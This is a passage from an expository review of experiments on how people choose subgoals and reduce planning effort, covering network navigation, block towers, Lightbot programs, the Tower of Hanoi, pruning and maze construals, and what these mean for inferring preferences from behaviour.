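Places with high betweenness also tend to get the most visits, so someone who just named the most familiar place would seem to have chosen a good subgoal. To separate betweenness from familiarity, Correa and colleagues alternated 30 longer trips with 30 filler trips, each a single step between neighbouring places. The program chose fillers that avoided the most-visited place and added visits to places nearly as popular, which evened out the visits without changing the network.

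After the practice, people answered three kinds of question:

- For each of ten trips, they chose a place they would visit along the way.
- For the same ten trips, they chose a place they would set as a subgoal, or clicked on the goal if they would set none.
- Once, at the end, they chose a place to use for instant teleportation.

Correa and colleagues compared how often people chose each place in answer to each question. Answers to the first two questions agreed almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.98), but answers to the teleportation question agreed less well with either (0.58). The teleportation question resembles the bus-stop question, so the lower correlation is another reason to doubt that a good place to jump to is the same as a good subgoal. However, each person answered the teleportation question only once, which makes its results noisier.

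Correa and colleagues then fitted each theory's scores to people's answers. Their likelihood statistics can be converted into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that a fitted theory gives to the place a person actually chose:

| Theory or measure | Place along the way | Subgoal | Teleportation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betweenness centrality | 22.3% | 20.2% | 15.1% |
| Planning cost, iterative deepening | 21.3% | 19.7% | 13.8% |
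| Planning cost, breadth-first search | 20.6% | 18.8% | 12.9% |
| Description length | 20.2% | 18.2% | 13.4% |
| Hidden regions | 20.1% | 17.9% | 13.3% |
| Number of visits in practice | 19.7% | 17.4% | 13.3% |
| Degree centrality | 18.8% | 16.7% | 13.4% |
| Planning cost, random walk | 18.7% | 14.9% | 12.8% |
| Random guessing | 16.7% | 14.3% | 12.5% |

Betweenness predicted the answers best on all three questions. Among the theories that derive subgoals from an objective worth optimising, the one based on planning cost with iterative deepening predicted best each time. Correa and colleagues preregistered only one comparison, between that theory and the one based on description length, and the planning-cost theory predicted the answers clearly better.

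The differences are reliable because there were about 8,060 answers to each of the first two questions, but they are small for any single answer. On the subgoal question, betweenness is only half a percentage point better than planning cost, and both are about six points better than guessing. One likely reason is that the fitted theories were based on a place's usefulness across the whole network, while people were answering about particular trips. A central place is a poor subgoal for a trip that leads away from it. An observer who took account of the person's start and destination should be able to do better.

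A plain count of visits did worse than betweenness, but the fillers don't rule out a slightly cleverer memory strategy, in which people count only the places they pass through on the way to somewhere else. A filler is a one-step trip with no places in between, so it adds nothing to that count. A person using this strategy would still favour places with high betweenness, however many fillers they made.

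### Whether people can report their subgoals

These results depend on people's own reports of their subgoals. To check the reports, Correa and colleagues looked at trips that a person had made during practice and later answered a question about. They kept a trip only if it had several shortest routes and the person had taken one of them. If people use the subgoals they name, they should have chosen a route through the named place.

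People passed through the place they named on 75.4% of these trips. A random choice among the shortest routes would have passed through it on 70.5%, because many of those routes go through it anyway. The difference is about five trips in 100, roughly a sixth of the 30 or so on which random choice would miss the named place. For the question about a place along the way, the figures were 70.6% for people and 65.2% for random choice.

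The true link could be stronger than this, because people made the trips several minutes before they answered, while they were still learning the network, and may have changed their minds. It could also be weaker, because people might name a place because they remember going that way, even if they had not aimed for it. Correa and colleagues asked the questions after the practice so that they could not influence the routes, but this means the answers may partly reflect the routes people had taken.

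Other checks gave mixed results. People who named a subgoal more often, instead of clicking on the goal, had taken shorter routes (a correlation of −0.29 with route length) but had not been any faster. People slowed down at the places they later named as subgoals, as they might if they stopped there to plan the next part of the trip. Correa and colleagues had not planned this last analysis in advance, and their theory makes no prediction about when people plan.

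The instructions may also have affected the answers. During practice, people read on the screen that setting subgoals might help, so we can't tell from the experiment how often they would set them unprompted. Correa and colleagues thought this prompt was unlikely to change which subgoals people chose. However, the tutorial's example of a subgoal was the midpoint of a road trip across the country. People who took the example literally would have looked for places in the middle, which tend to have high betweenness.

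Running the experiment online made it harder to control what people looked at. A quarter of the 806 participants admitted to drawing or photographing the map, though the results were similar among those who said they had not. The network also had only eight places, so choosing subgoals could save little planning. Someone who knew it well could compare every sensible route in a few seconds. It is uncertain whether people would show the same preferences in a city.

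Asking people for subgoals also assumes that they can state what they have learned. Nussenbaum, Kahn and colleagues point out in *Shifts in learning dynamics drive developmental improvements in the acquisition of structured knowledge* that children are good at picking up patterns from sequences, but that their explicit knowledge often ends up different from that of adults. A child's answers might therefore be a poor guide to how the child plans.

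### Eye movements and learned preferences

Researchers can study planning without asking people about it by tracking their eye movements. In *Gaze dynamics prior to navigation support hierarchical planning*, Gordon, Chuang and Pezzulo (2026) gave 34 people in virtual-reality headsets 15 seconds to study a map of waterways from above. The participants then had 30 seconds to steer a boat to two goals, which could be at any of three or six marked locations. While studying the map, they looked most at the squares that mattered most for keeping its parts connected, which are much like bottlenecks.

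Their gaze also tended to start far from the boat and move closer to it, with smaller jumps and longer pauses over time. Someone searching forward one step at a time would be expected to start near the boat and look further and further away. Gordon and colleagues interpret this pattern as a sign of hierarchical planning. It agrees with the network experiments, but people had another reason to look at narrow passages, because touching an obstacle ended the trip.

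Li and McClelland (2025), in *Learning to Decompose*, studied how people could come to favour places with high betweenness without calculating it. They trained small artificial neural networks to find shortest routes on the same 30 networks that Correa and colleagues had used. When a trip had several equally short routes, the training included each of them equally often. On trips that were not in the training, the models tended to produce routes through places with high betweenness, though the effect was small. The effect remained when filler trips were added. Models that learned to produce random routes, or routes that visit every place once, did not show this tendency.

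The models favored central places because these places turn up in the answers to many different trips, and what a model learns from one trip carries over to others. The preference was strongest early in training and weakened as the models learned the right answers for individual trips. If people learn in the same way, they should favor central places most when they are new to a town. But the models trained on nearly four million examples, while the people in the experiment made 60 trips, so the comparison can only suggest a mechanism.

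This training did not reward the models for saving computation. People's preference for central places is therefore weaker evidence for the planning-cost theory than it first appears, because practice on efficient routes could also produce it. As with the woman's detour by the café, a map could help to tell the two explanations apart, because a preference learned from past trips may persist once a map removes the need to save thought. On Tomov and colleagues' ring, many people kept taking the longer way even when they could see the map.

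## Experiments in which people build towers, write programs and solve puzzles

In the network experiments, someone who chose a poor subgoal lost a few steps and could always turn back. Mistakes in everyday jobs, such as drilling a hole in the wrong place, are often harder to undo. Researchers also had to ask people for their subgoals or guess them from routes. Two newer tasks each address one of these problems. In one, people build towers from blocks that they can't move once they've placed them, and in the other they write short programs whose parts anyone can read. The Tower of Hanoi, a much older task, adds evidence on how a subgoal can mislead people.

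### Towers that people can't take apart

Binder, Mattar and colleagues (2025), in *Humans Select Subgoals That Balance Immediate and Future Cognitive Costs*, asked people to exactly fill the outline of a tower on a screen. People could use as many blocks as they liked, each one square wide and two or three squares long. The blocks obeyed gravity, and people could not move a block after placing it. They could therefore reach a dead end, for example by leaving a single-square gap that no block would fit.

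A subgoal in this task is a rectangular part of the outline, such as the left-hand side up to a certain height. A builder can decide to finish that part first before working out where each block should go. Binder and colleagues give each subgoal a utility:

U = P − λC

P is the share of the whole tower that the subgoal fills, and C is the amount of planning needed to fill it. λ sets how heavily that planning counts against progress. A builder with λ = 0 chooses the largest part available, while one with a high λ chooses small, easy parts.

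Suppose λ is 0.02 and a builder measures planning effort by the number of partly built towers they have to consider. Filling the right half of the tower requires considering 20, and filling the left quarter requires considering 5. The right half has a utility of 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 and the left quarter has 0.25 − 0.1 = 0.15. A myopic builder, who considers only the next subgoal, starts with the left quarter.

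Now suppose that planning the remainder has a cost of 40 if the builder starts with the left quarter, but 10 if the builder starts with the right half. A lookahead strategy adds the utility of the next subgoal to that of the first. Starting with the quarter then scores 0.15 + (0.75 − 0.8) = 0.1, and starting with the half scores 0.1 + (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.4, so the builder starts with the half.

A full-decomposition strategy divides the whole tower into parts in advance and picks the division that requires the least planning in total. Progress does not affect this choice because every complete division fills the whole tower. In the resource-rational theory of Correa and colleagues, the planner also chooses the whole sequence of subgoals at the start, whereas the myopic and lookahead builders plan a part, build it and then plan again.

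Binder and colleagues simulated these strategies on 500 towers. With λ at 0.1, the myopic strategy reached a dead end on 68% of them and the lookahead strategy on 17%. The myopic strategy kept choosing parts of the tower that it could fill but that left a remainder no blocks could complete. Penalizing planning more heavily made dead ends more common.

Subgoals greatly reduced the search for block placements. On the towers that every strategy could finish, a search without subgoals evaluated about 1,340 partly built towers on average, compared with about 14 for the myopic strategy and about 9 for lookahead. But these counts exclude the work of choosing subgoals. Lookahead compared about 1,141 candidate subgoals per tower and the myopic strategy 111, and the simulation had to solve a candidate to find out how much planning it required. A person who chose subgoals this way would save little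 or no effort, so lookahead saves effort only if people can judge how hard a subgoal will be without solving it.

### Judging how hard a part will be

To measure how much effort people put into planning, Binder and colleagues gave 80 volunteers one part of a tower at a time. The volunteers could think for as long as they liked, but once they started building they had four seconds for each block. They thought for about nine seconds on average.

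The researchers compared these times with the work done by best-first search, an algorithm that always continues from whichever partly built tower fills the most of the outline. Parts that took the algorithm more work tended to take people longer (a rank correlation of 0.56). Breadth-first search predicted people's times less well (0.35). Visible features of a part, especially the number of holes in it, helped to predict the times even after the researchers controlled for the algorithm's work, so people may judge difficulty partly by how a part looks.

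In the next experiment, 79 other people saw two equally large parts of the same tower and chose one to build. They picked the one with the shorter planning time on 72.6% of trials. They took 6.7 seconds to choose, while people in the first experiment had needed about 10 seconds to plan just one of these parts. So people can judge difficulty fairly well without working out a full solution, at least for these pairs, which the researchers had selected for large differences in planning time.

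Binder and colleagues also describe this as a preference for easier subgoals, but the instructions asked people to choose the part that "seemed easier to complete quickly". Someone who enjoyed hard puzzles would have picked the same part. The 72.6% therefore measures how accurately people judge difficulty.

The last experiment is better evidence of what people prefer. Two samples, each of 100 people, saw 12 pairs of subgoals and chose which subgoal in each pair to start with. The two subgoals were about equally large and about equally hard, but one left the rest of the tower harder to build. This time people had to finish the tower, so they had a reason to care about what was left.

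In both samples, strategies that counted future costs predicted the choices better than the myopic strategy. Binder and colleagues scored each strategy on a scale from 0%, the fit of a coin toss, to 100%, the best fit possible for a model that makes the same prediction for everyone. The strategies that counted future costs scored a little under 50% in each sample. The myopic strategy scored about 15% in the first sample and did no better than a coin toss in the second. Versions that considered only progress, or only planning cost, predicted the choices less well than the full versions.

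The published figures appear to be totals over each person's 12 choices. If so, in the first sample the strategies that counted future costs gave the typical choice a probability of about 52%, and even the best achievable fit gave it only about 54%. People disagreed a lot about these pairs, and something that the strategies leave out also affected their choices. The experiment could not show whether people look one subgoal ahead or divide up the whole tower, because the researchers had not chosen the pairs to distinguish those two strategies.

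Some of the disagreement may reflect real differences between people. Afterwards, 57% of the first sample and 46% of the second said they had usually or always considered the difficulty of later parts. Counting future costs improved the predictions more for these people than for their sample as a whole. It made no reliable difference for the people who said they had rarely or never considered later difficulty, who made up 23% of the first sample and 27% of the second. These two groups had only about 25 people each, so their members may have been myopic or may have used some other method.

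These differences matter to an observer because a single choice by a shortsighted builder can make a tower impossible to finish. An observer who assumed that everyone looks ahead might conclude that the builder preferred an unfinished tower.

The researchers supplied all the subgoals in these experiments, so we can't tell from the results whether people would divide a tower into rectangles on their own. Earlier work had found that adults and children tend to build with Lego in layers. But participants in these experiments had little or no preference for wide parts over tall ones, choosing the wider part 53.5% of the time in one sample and 49.6% in the other.

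### Programs with reusable parts

Lightbot is an educational game in which the player programs a robot to light every blue square on a grid. The robot has five commands: walk, jump, turn left, turn right and activate light. Players can also write subroutines, which are much like options. A subroutine is a sequence of commands that players write once and can call as often as they like, with each call counting as one instruction.

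A short program can produce a long route if it uses subroutines. *Representational efficiency outweighs action efficiency in human program induction* (Sanborn, Bourgin and colleagues, 2018) uses a puzzle whose shortest solution takes 46 actions. Even with subroutines, a program for that route needs 29 instructions. Another route takes 87 actions but is so repetitive that its program needs only 22 instructions. Players therefore have to choose between the route with fewer actions and the one with the shorter program.

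Sanborn and colleagues gave six puzzles, most of them with this kind of conflict, to 164 people who reported no programming experience. More than half of the solutions from people who could not use subroutines were as short as the best the researchers had found. People who could use subroutines wrote shorter programs that made the robot take more actions, even when they received the same bonus for any working program.

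A shorter program also takes less dragging and dropping with the mouse, so people might prefer it for that reason alone. The solutions of people who had neither subroutines nor a bonus for brevity are more informative. On two of the three puzzles that allowed the comparison, they wrote more repetitive sequences than people who were paid to be brief. Repetition took extra commands and mouse work, so they may have repeated themselves because it made the sequence easier to plan or remember. Both differences were only just statistically significant.

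In *Exploring the hierarchical structure of human plans via program generation*, Correa, Sanborn and colleagues (2025) asked whether a preference for short programs and short walks is enough to explain what people write. They analysed programs from 171 people with little or no programming experience, who each worked on ten puzzles and earned more for shorter programs.

In one puzzle, a common solution sends the robot along an S-shaped path. It defines a subroutine of four commands (walk, walk, walk, activate light) and calls it three times. The main program has nine instructions, including the three calls, so the whole program is 9 + 4 = 13 instructions long and the robot takes 6 + (3 × 4) = 18 actions. A rarer solution is also 13 instructions long but calls its subroutine only twice and needs fewer actions. More people wrote the program with three calls, even though someone who cared only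 about program length would have no preference between the two, and someone who also cared about the number of actions would choose the rarer one.

In another puzzle, the common program was longer than a rarer one that moved the robot in the same way. The common program used one short subroutine many times, while the rarer one had more subroutines and used each less often. People who wrote the longer program gave up part of their bonus, although they may not have found the shorter one.

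### A model of reuse

Correa and colleagues explain these choices with a model called grammar induction, which treats a program as if someone had written it at random, one instruction at a time. Each instruction is a basic command, a call to a new subroutine or a call to an existing one. The more often the program has called a subroutine, the more likely the next call is to go to it. Tomov and colleagues use the same rule for how regions grow.

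The programs for the S-shaped path show how the model favours reuse. The common program has one more call and one fewer basic command than the rarer one. In the settings Correa and colleagues use to illustrate the model, each instruction has a probability of 1/2 of being a call, and a subroutine that has received both earlier calls gets the third with a probability of 2/3. The extra call therefore has a probability of 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The basic command it replaces is one of five, so it has a probability of 1/2 × 1/5 = 1/10. The programs are otherwise equally probable, so the common one is about 3.3 times as likely as the rarer one.

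Correa and colleagues then fitted six models to all the programs. They first tidied the programs to match them to a computer-generated list of possible solutions, which altered 52% of the programs. For example, they replaced commands with a call to an existing subroutine wherever one would fit, and wrote out in full any subroutine that a program called only once. Such changes make people look more inclined to reuse subroutines than they were, so the researchers repeated the analysis on the original programs.

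The table shows each model's score on the Bayesian information criterion, which measures how badly a model fits and adds a penalty for each adjustable parameter. Lower scores are better.

| Model | Tidied programs | Original programs |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 43,419 | 43,421 |
| Program length | 33,582 | 36,869 |
| Number of actions | 31,769 | 33,337 |
| Program length and number of actions | 30,549 | 33,043 |
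| Grammar induction | 26,987 | 31,436 |
| Grammar induction and number of actions | 25,680 | 29,840 |

Grammar induction does best in both columns, but its lead over the combination of program length and number of actions shrinks by more than half when the analysis uses the original programs. The fitted model is also much more likely to create new subroutines in that analysis.

The scores are weaker evidence for a preference for reuse than they seem. In the version fitted to the tidied programs without the number of actions, only 12% of instructions are calls, instead of half, and new subroutines are more likely. For the S-shaped path, the third call then has a probability of 0.12 × 0.32 = 0.04, compared with 0.88 × 0.2 = 0.18 for the basic command. The fitted model therefore gives a higher probability to the program that fewer people wrote. Adding the number of actions doesn't correct this,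 because the rarer program also takes fewer actions.

The model may fit well overall because it can treat calls as less likely than basic commands, while the program-length model has to treat all instructions alike. Correa and colleagues did not test a model that made calls less likely but had no bias towards popular subroutines. Their pairs of programs are more direct evidence for reuse, although they are a few hand-picked examples.

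People also didn't always reuse a subroutine when they could. In one puzzle, they called the same subroutine (turn left, jump, activate light) three times and then wrote separate commands to reach the last light. A fourth call would have shortened the program by one instruction but made the robot take one more turn, and nobody wrote that version. People cared about the number of actions although they were not paid to reduce it. They may have found a short route first and then looked for repetition in it.

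People were paid to write short programs but wrote longer ones with more reuse, so the payment can't explain that choice. It does make the experiment a poor guide to how much people care about brevity when they aren't paid for it. The game also showed empty subroutines on the screen, which may have encouraged people to use them. They might reuse steps less when dividing up a real errand.

People may reuse subroutines because it lets them think less. People who wrote common programs finished sooner and tested their programs fewer times, even after the researchers accounted for program length and the number of actions. Someone who has checked that a subroutine works can call it again without thinking through each command. But this is only a correlation, and the common programs may have been easier to find.

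People also differed in how much they used subroutines. Some wrote short programs with several long subroutines, and others wrote long programs with few subroutines or short ones. Only 5% to 35% of people wrote the most popular program for a given puzzle.

### Why one route through the Tower of Hanoi is more popular

In the three-disk Tower of Hanoi, crossing a border between regions means moving the largest disk. Suppose this disk is on the left rod and the two smaller disks are on the right rod. The player has to get the largest disk to the right rod with the smallest on top of it, and the middle-sized disk to the left rod. There are two ways to do it in six moves:

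- Move the two smaller disks to the middle rod (three moves), move the largest disk to the right rod (one move), then put the smaller disks in their places (two moves).
- Move the largest disk to the middle rod (one move), move the two smaller disks to the left rod (three moves), move the largest disk to the right rod (one move), then put the smallest on top of it (one move).

Donnarumma and colleagues report that people chose the route that required moving the largest disk only once in 72% of cases. This figure appears to come from the experiment in *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy*, so it isn't independent confirmation of the preference found there.

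Both groups of researchers attribute the preference to how people divide the puzzle into regions, but means-ends analysis explains it more simply. The biggest difference between the start and the goal is that the largest disk is on the wrong rod. The smaller disks are in its way, so moving them to the middle rod becomes a subgoal, which puts the player on the more popular route. The less popular route begins by moving the largest disk to another wrong rod.

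Donnarumma and colleagues' simulated planner also preferred the popular route. Its preference grew with each round of voting between possible plans and reached 72% after four, so how closely it matches people depends on when the voting stops. The researchers put little weight on the exact number. They also cite evidence that people take longest to decide on a move of the largest disk, less time for the middle-sized one and least for the smallest. People in one of the network experiments likewise slowed down at the places they later named as subgoals.

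### Subgoals that only look like progress

Now suppose the largest disk is on the left rod, the two smaller disks are on the middle rod, and the goal is to have all three on the middle rod. This takes seven moves, the most that any three-disk puzzle needs, even though two of the disks already appear to be in place. The player has to take both smaller disks off the middle rod (three moves), move the largest disk there (one move), and bring the others back (three moves). Someone whose subgoal is to keep as many disks as possible on the middle rod will avoid the first of these moves.

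Donnarumma and colleagues simulated this mistake by having the planner favour subgoals that looked like the goal. Its most frequent solution for moving a whole tower from one rod to another then took nine steps, compared with the minimum of seven when it chose subgoals in the usual way.

Donnarumma and colleagues compared their simulations with an earlier study of patients with damage to the prefrontal lobe, who had particular trouble with moves that seemed to lead away from the goal. The simulation reproduced this pattern when resemblance to the goal guided 85% of the search for simulated patients and 15% for simulated healthy people. But the researchers chose those percentages themselves, and the real patients had solved a harder, five-disk version of the puzzle, so the match shows only that misleading subgoals could explain the patients' difficulty.

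Judging a subgoal by its resemblance to the goal takes little thought, and it works on easy puzzles. Donnarumma and colleagues therefore predict that people will do it more when they have something else on their mind. This strategy resembles the myopic strategy for building towers, since both favour immediate progress over what comes later. A Tower of Hanoi player can undo a bad move with extra moves, but a builder who can't move blocks already placed may be unable to finish.

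### Progress, planning cost and reuse

We can't tell from the three tasks which of these motives is strongest, because each task held different things constant. In the tower experiments, the two subgoals were about equally large, so neither offered much more progress than the other. The two Tower of Hanoi routes had the same number of moves, and the puzzles offered little chance to measure reuse. The clearest Lightbot comparison held program length constant, but the researchers did not measure how much thought each program required.

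People's wish to plan less and their preference for reusing parts may therefore be the same motive. If people reuse a part only because they do not have to plan it again, adding a separate preference for reuse would count the same benefit twice. An experiment could separate the two with a task in which reusing a part takes more thought than starting afresh, for instance because the person first has to work out how to reach a place where the old part applies. Someone who still chose the old part would have a preference for reuse itself.

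An observer of the woman with the letter would face the same problem. If she has already gone by way of the café during a long errand, she may do so again on the next leg, even if another landmark would serve equally well. Her repeated visits would make it look as if she liked the café. Lightbot players could not carry subroutines from one puzzle to the next, so it is unknown whether her tendency to reuse a landmark would last until her next errand.

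## Experiments on how people cut the effort of planning

Setting a subgoal is only one way to make planning easier. The woman with the letter could also drop a route as soon as she thinks of something unpleasant along it, repeat a sequence of turns she worked out last week, or plan with a mental map that leaves out most of the town. Any of these could take her past the café even if she never chose it as a subgoal.

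In *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2026) point out that nobody can observe planning directly. Researchers therefore mostly model each strategy, fit the models to people's choices and see which one predicts them best.

### Stopping at a large loss

Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012), in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, showed 46 volunteers six boxes on a screen. From each box, two keys led to two other boxes, and each move gained or lost points. The largest gain was always 140 points, and the largest loss was 70, 100 or 140, depending on the group. On each trial, people started at a random box and had to make two to eight moves, trying to finish with as many points as they could. On half the trials, they had to choose the whole sequence before making any move.

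Eight moves allow 2^8 = 256 sequences, too many for most people to compare. Huys and colleagues suspected that people prune, which means that they stop thinking about a sequence once it runs into a large loss. Their model gives a sequence the value

V = r + (1 − σ)V′

Here r is the points from the next move, V′ is the value of everything after it, and σ is the probability that the person stops planning there and counts the rest as zero. σ can take one value after large losses and another after all other moves. A sequence that loses 100 points and then gains 140 is worth 40 points, but someone who stops half the time after a large loss values it on average at −100 + 0.5 × 140 = −30, and will tend to avoid it.

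A model that always looked ahead to the last move predicted 77% of choices, compared with 50% for guessing. The best model predicted 91%. It included both kinds of stopping and an attraction to boxes that had been rewarding in the past, so the 14-percentage-point improvement can't be attributed to pruning alone. The estimated σ was higher after large losses than after other moves for 40 of the 46 people.

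Someone who considered every sequence in full but weighed losses more heavily than gains would avoid the same sequences. In the example, though, the loss of 100 would have to count as 240 to make the sequence look as bad as it would if the person ignored the gain. Huys and colleagues estimated that people gave the largest losses about 1.4 times the weight of equally large gains, which would make the sequence worth zero rather than −100. Adding pruning to a model that already let each person weigh gains and losses differently also improved its predictions.

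This distinction matters for a value learner. The woman may avoid a street because she hates it, which is a preference, or because she never thinks about what lies beyond it, in which case she might be glad to hear that the street is worth walking down.

Whether pruning is a reflex or a sensible use of limited time is still in dispute. In the group that could lose 140, pruning did not reduce the points people could earn, because there was always an equally good sequence without a large loss. Pruning lost people the most points in the group that could lose 70, yet the researchers found no difference between the groups in how much people pruned. They concluded that people prune reflexively, though with 15 or 16 people per group, the study could have missed a moderate difference. *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values* describes an alternative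 in which people think further about a branch only when this is likely to be worthwhile, and use values remembered from experience for the branches they leave unexplored. According to Kuperwajs and colleagues, models of this type reproduce some of the results from the six-box task. Huys and colleagues had tried something similar, using a box's learned attractiveness as an estimate of the value of whatever lay beyond it, but this did not improve their model.

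People also differed in how much they pruned. All 46 were healthy, but those who reported more symptoms of low mood were more likely to stop after a large loss. The link held after adjusting for age, gender, verbal intelligence and working memory. The researchers had also predicted a link with neuroticism but did not find one.

From one box, people could give up 20 points to reach a second box, where the next move brought a large reward. With at least two moves left, they did this 90% of the time. With only one move left, the reward was out of reach and the other key would have gained them 20 points, but they still went to the second box on about 40% of trials. They may have come to like the box, or they may have pressed the key out of habit.

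### Splitting sequences and storing the pieces

In *Interplay of approximate planning strategies*, Huys, Lally and colleagues (2015) used a later version of the task and found that people combine pruning with subgoals. People split long sequences into fragments, each with its own subgoal, and the subgoals they chose reduced computation by nearly as much as possible. Within a fragment, they still pruned after large losses and sometimes just took the next step that looked best.

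Daniel, Schuck and Niv (2015), in *How to divide and conquer the world, one step at a time*, a commentary on that experiment, explain that most fragments ended with the one move that gained 140 points. They doubt that people would split a task so well without such an obvious reward. The reward causes another problem for anyone who wants to learn about preferences. Because the subgoal was also the most rewarding move in the task, people had good reason to aim for it even if it did nothing to simplify their planning.

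People also stored fragments and reused them, which computer scientists call memoization. Different people came to favour different sequences for reaching the same subgoal, depending on what they had done early in the task. A stored sequence can therefore reflect a person's first few attempts more than what they want.

Daniel and colleagues discuss one five-move problem that shows how hard it is to tell these strategies apart. The best sequence collects the 140 points twice but takes three losses of 70, for a total of 280 − 210 = 70. The sequence people chose most often is worth 60, which means that it collects the 140 once and loses 20 four times. There are at least four possible reasons for choosing it:

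- Someone who stops half the time after a large loss, and never otherwise, values the best sequence at −35 and the popular one at 60.
- Someone who plans only as far as the first gain of 140 has 70 points by then on the best sequence and more than that on the popular one.
- Someone who gives all losses 1.4 times their real weight values the best sequence at 280 − 294 = −14 and the popular one at 140 − 112 = 28.
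- Someone who has taken the popular sequence before may simply repeat it.

No single choice can separate these explanations. The researchers needed many trials from each person, with different starting boxes and different numbers of moves.

### Planning with most of the maze left out

People had too many sequences to consider in the six-box task, and in a cluttered maze they also have too many objects to keep in mind. Mark Ho and colleagues proposed in 2022 that people plan with a simplified picture of the maze, which they called a construal. In their theory, a construal's score is the quality of the plan it leads to, minus a penalty for each object it includes. It is therefore worth including a wall that would block the best route, but not one in a far corner.

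Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026) object in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* that finding the best construal takes more work than planning with everything included. A maze with ten walls has 2^10 = 1,024 possible construals, and the only exact way to score one is to check its plan against the full maze. The same objection applies to theories of subgoals.

In Chen and colleagues' alternative, the simulated person builds the picture while planning. At first it contains the goal, their own position and the cross-shaped wall in the middle of every maze. They plan a path as if there were no other walls, then follow it in imagination, checking the real maze one step ahead. If the next step would hit a wall, they add that wall to the picture and plan a new path from that point. They may also forget walls they have not needed for a while.

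The two theories make different predictions when two ways round the cross would be equally good except that a wall blocks the left one further on. Ho and colleagues' theory predicts that everyone will include that wall, because it determines which way is better. The just-in-time model predicts that only people who happen to imagine going left will notice it.

To test the models, Chen and colleagues reanalysed nine experiments by Ho and colleagues. In two of these, the program hid the walls while people planned, and they could reveal a wall by moving the mouse over it. The just-in-time model was better than Ho and colleagues' theory at predicting which walls people would reveal, with correlations of 0.88 against 0.65 in one experiment and 0.95 against 0.74 in the other. But hiding the walls gave the just-in-time model an advantage, because people couldn't judge which walls were relevant before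 they had seen them. In a third experiment, people saw the whole maze while planning and then had to remember where the walls had been. The models did almost equally well in this experiment, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.93.

A different task distinguishes the just-in-time model from Ho and colleagues' theory more clearly. People saw a ball above an array of obstacles and predicted which of five sections of the floor it would land in. The ball would hit some obstacles that had almost no effect on which section it landed in. Other obstacles would change the section, but the ball would hit them only about half the time. People remembered the first kind better, as the just-in-time model predicts. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.84 with people's memories, compared with −0.65 for Ho and colleagues' theory. Chen and colleagues had not adjusted either model to fit this experiment.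 The result is strong evidence about how people simulate a falling ball, but the task did not involve choosing a route.

If people plan routes through mazes in the same way, their paths will depend partly on which direction they first considered. The simulated person replans from the point where the imagined path met a wall, so the final path can run up to the wall and then turn, even if another direction from the start would have been shorter. Someone watching might think the person wanted to visit the corner where they turned. Chen and colleagues expect people to plan differently in their home town, where they can recall useful landmarks from past trips before they simulate any path.

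### Choosing the route that is easier to plan

These experiments infer planning effort from choices or memory. *Structurally guided task decomposition in spatial navigation tasks* (He, Correa and colleagues, 2023) varied that effort directly. Each maze had two routes to the goal that were mirror images of each other, but the walls around one made it harder to find. In one maze, both routes took 26 steps, but a search algorithm had to visit 53 squares to find the easier route and 63 to find the harder one.

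Forty people each solved 12 mazes. The share who took the easier route rose from 42.5% in the first maze to 67.5% in the last. The first figure may have been low by chance, since the trend fitted to all 12 mazes rises only from about 53% to 70%. The analysis treated repeated choices by the same person as if they came from different people, which can make a trend look more certain than it is. Even so, people seem to have learned to prefer the easier route. Almost a third did not choose it in the last maze, and they may have judged difficulty in another way or had no preference.

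Because the routes were equally long, this experiment can't show whether people would take a longer route if it needed less planning. *Structuring the Environment Nudges Participants Toward Hierarchical Over Shortest Path Planning* (Simonelli, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2025) tested this. Forty people steered an astronaut around a grid of 81 squares to collect three or four marked spheres. They were told which sphere to collect first. They could then go to the nearest marked sphere or to one of the same colour as the first, which was one step further away. The spheres were grouped by colour in half the trials, and the colours were scattered in the other half.

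People more often accepted the extra step and stayed with the same colour when the spheres stood in groups, and more often went to the nearest sphere when the colours were scattered. The reported comparisons of people's totals imply that, with grouped spheres, a randomly chosen person's number of same-colour choices would exceed a randomly chosen person's number of nearest-sphere choices about 75% of the time. With scattered spheres, the nearest-sphere number would be higher about 67% of the time. Rearranging the colours therefore reversed the usual preference, although neither layout made everyone choose alike.

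It is less clear that people stayed with one colour to save planning. After the first sphere, only two or three remained, which left two or six possible orders. People also preferred a sphere of the same colour to an equally distant one of another colour when the colours were scattered and grouping by colour did little to simplify the route. They may just find it natural to finish one colour before starting another.

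Afterwards, people reported relying on distance more than their choices showed. Simonelli and colleagues suggest that some may have mistaken the same-colour route for the shortest one. If so, those people were not trading distance for ease, and their stated reasons would mislead an observer.

People in other experiments also accepted small losses of efficiency, such as the extra step on Tomov and colleagues' ring of stations or the ten points lost in the six-box problem. None of these experiments gradually lengthened the easier route to find when people would give it up. Simonelli and colleagues propose doing so. A value learner would need the result to predict how long a detour someone will take to avoid thinking.

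### What an observer could measure

Suppose the woman's direct route to the post office runs through an underpass she dislikes, and past a gate that is sometimes locked. She might go by way of the café because it is her subgoal, because she stopped thinking about the direct route at the underpass, or because she forgot about the gate, found it locked and had to go round. The theories predict different responses to a few simple changes:

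| What the observer does | The café is a subgoal | She pruned at the underpass | She overlooked the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watches her first few turns | She heads for the café | She avoids the underpass | She heads for the gate |
| Blocks her usual street to the café | She finds another way to the café | She looks for another way to the post office | She looks for another way to the post office |
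| Offers a pleasant way round the underpass | She still goes to the café | She takes the direct route | Little changes |
| Reminds her about the gate before she leaves | Little changes | Little changes | She picks a route that avoids it |

No experiment has compared all three explanations in this way. The third test can't separate pruning from a real dislike of the underpass, since both would disappear with the underpass. The observer could instead leave the underpass as it is and tell her how much time the direct route would save. This gives her a reason to reconsider the route if she had pruned it, but she will still refuse if she dislikes the underpass enough.

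Stored sequences need another test. Tomov and colleagues explain that a person following an option checks where they are before each action, unlike a person running through a fixed sequence of actions. If the observer closes a street halfway along and puts up a sign well in advance, someone who checks each turn should respond to the sign, while someone running through the sequence may walk right up to the barrier.

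Experimenters can also vary how much time people have to think. Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues found that people plan fewer steps ahead under time pressure (*Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, 2016). If the woman goes by the café only when she has to decide quickly, she probably does so to save mental effort. If she goes there just as often when she is in no hurry, liking or habit becomes a more likely explanation.

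An observer may need several of these tests for the same person, because people combine strategies. In the 2015 experiment, participants pruned while searching for a route to a subgoal. The woman could be aiming for the café and still miss the quickest route there because it begins with an underpass.

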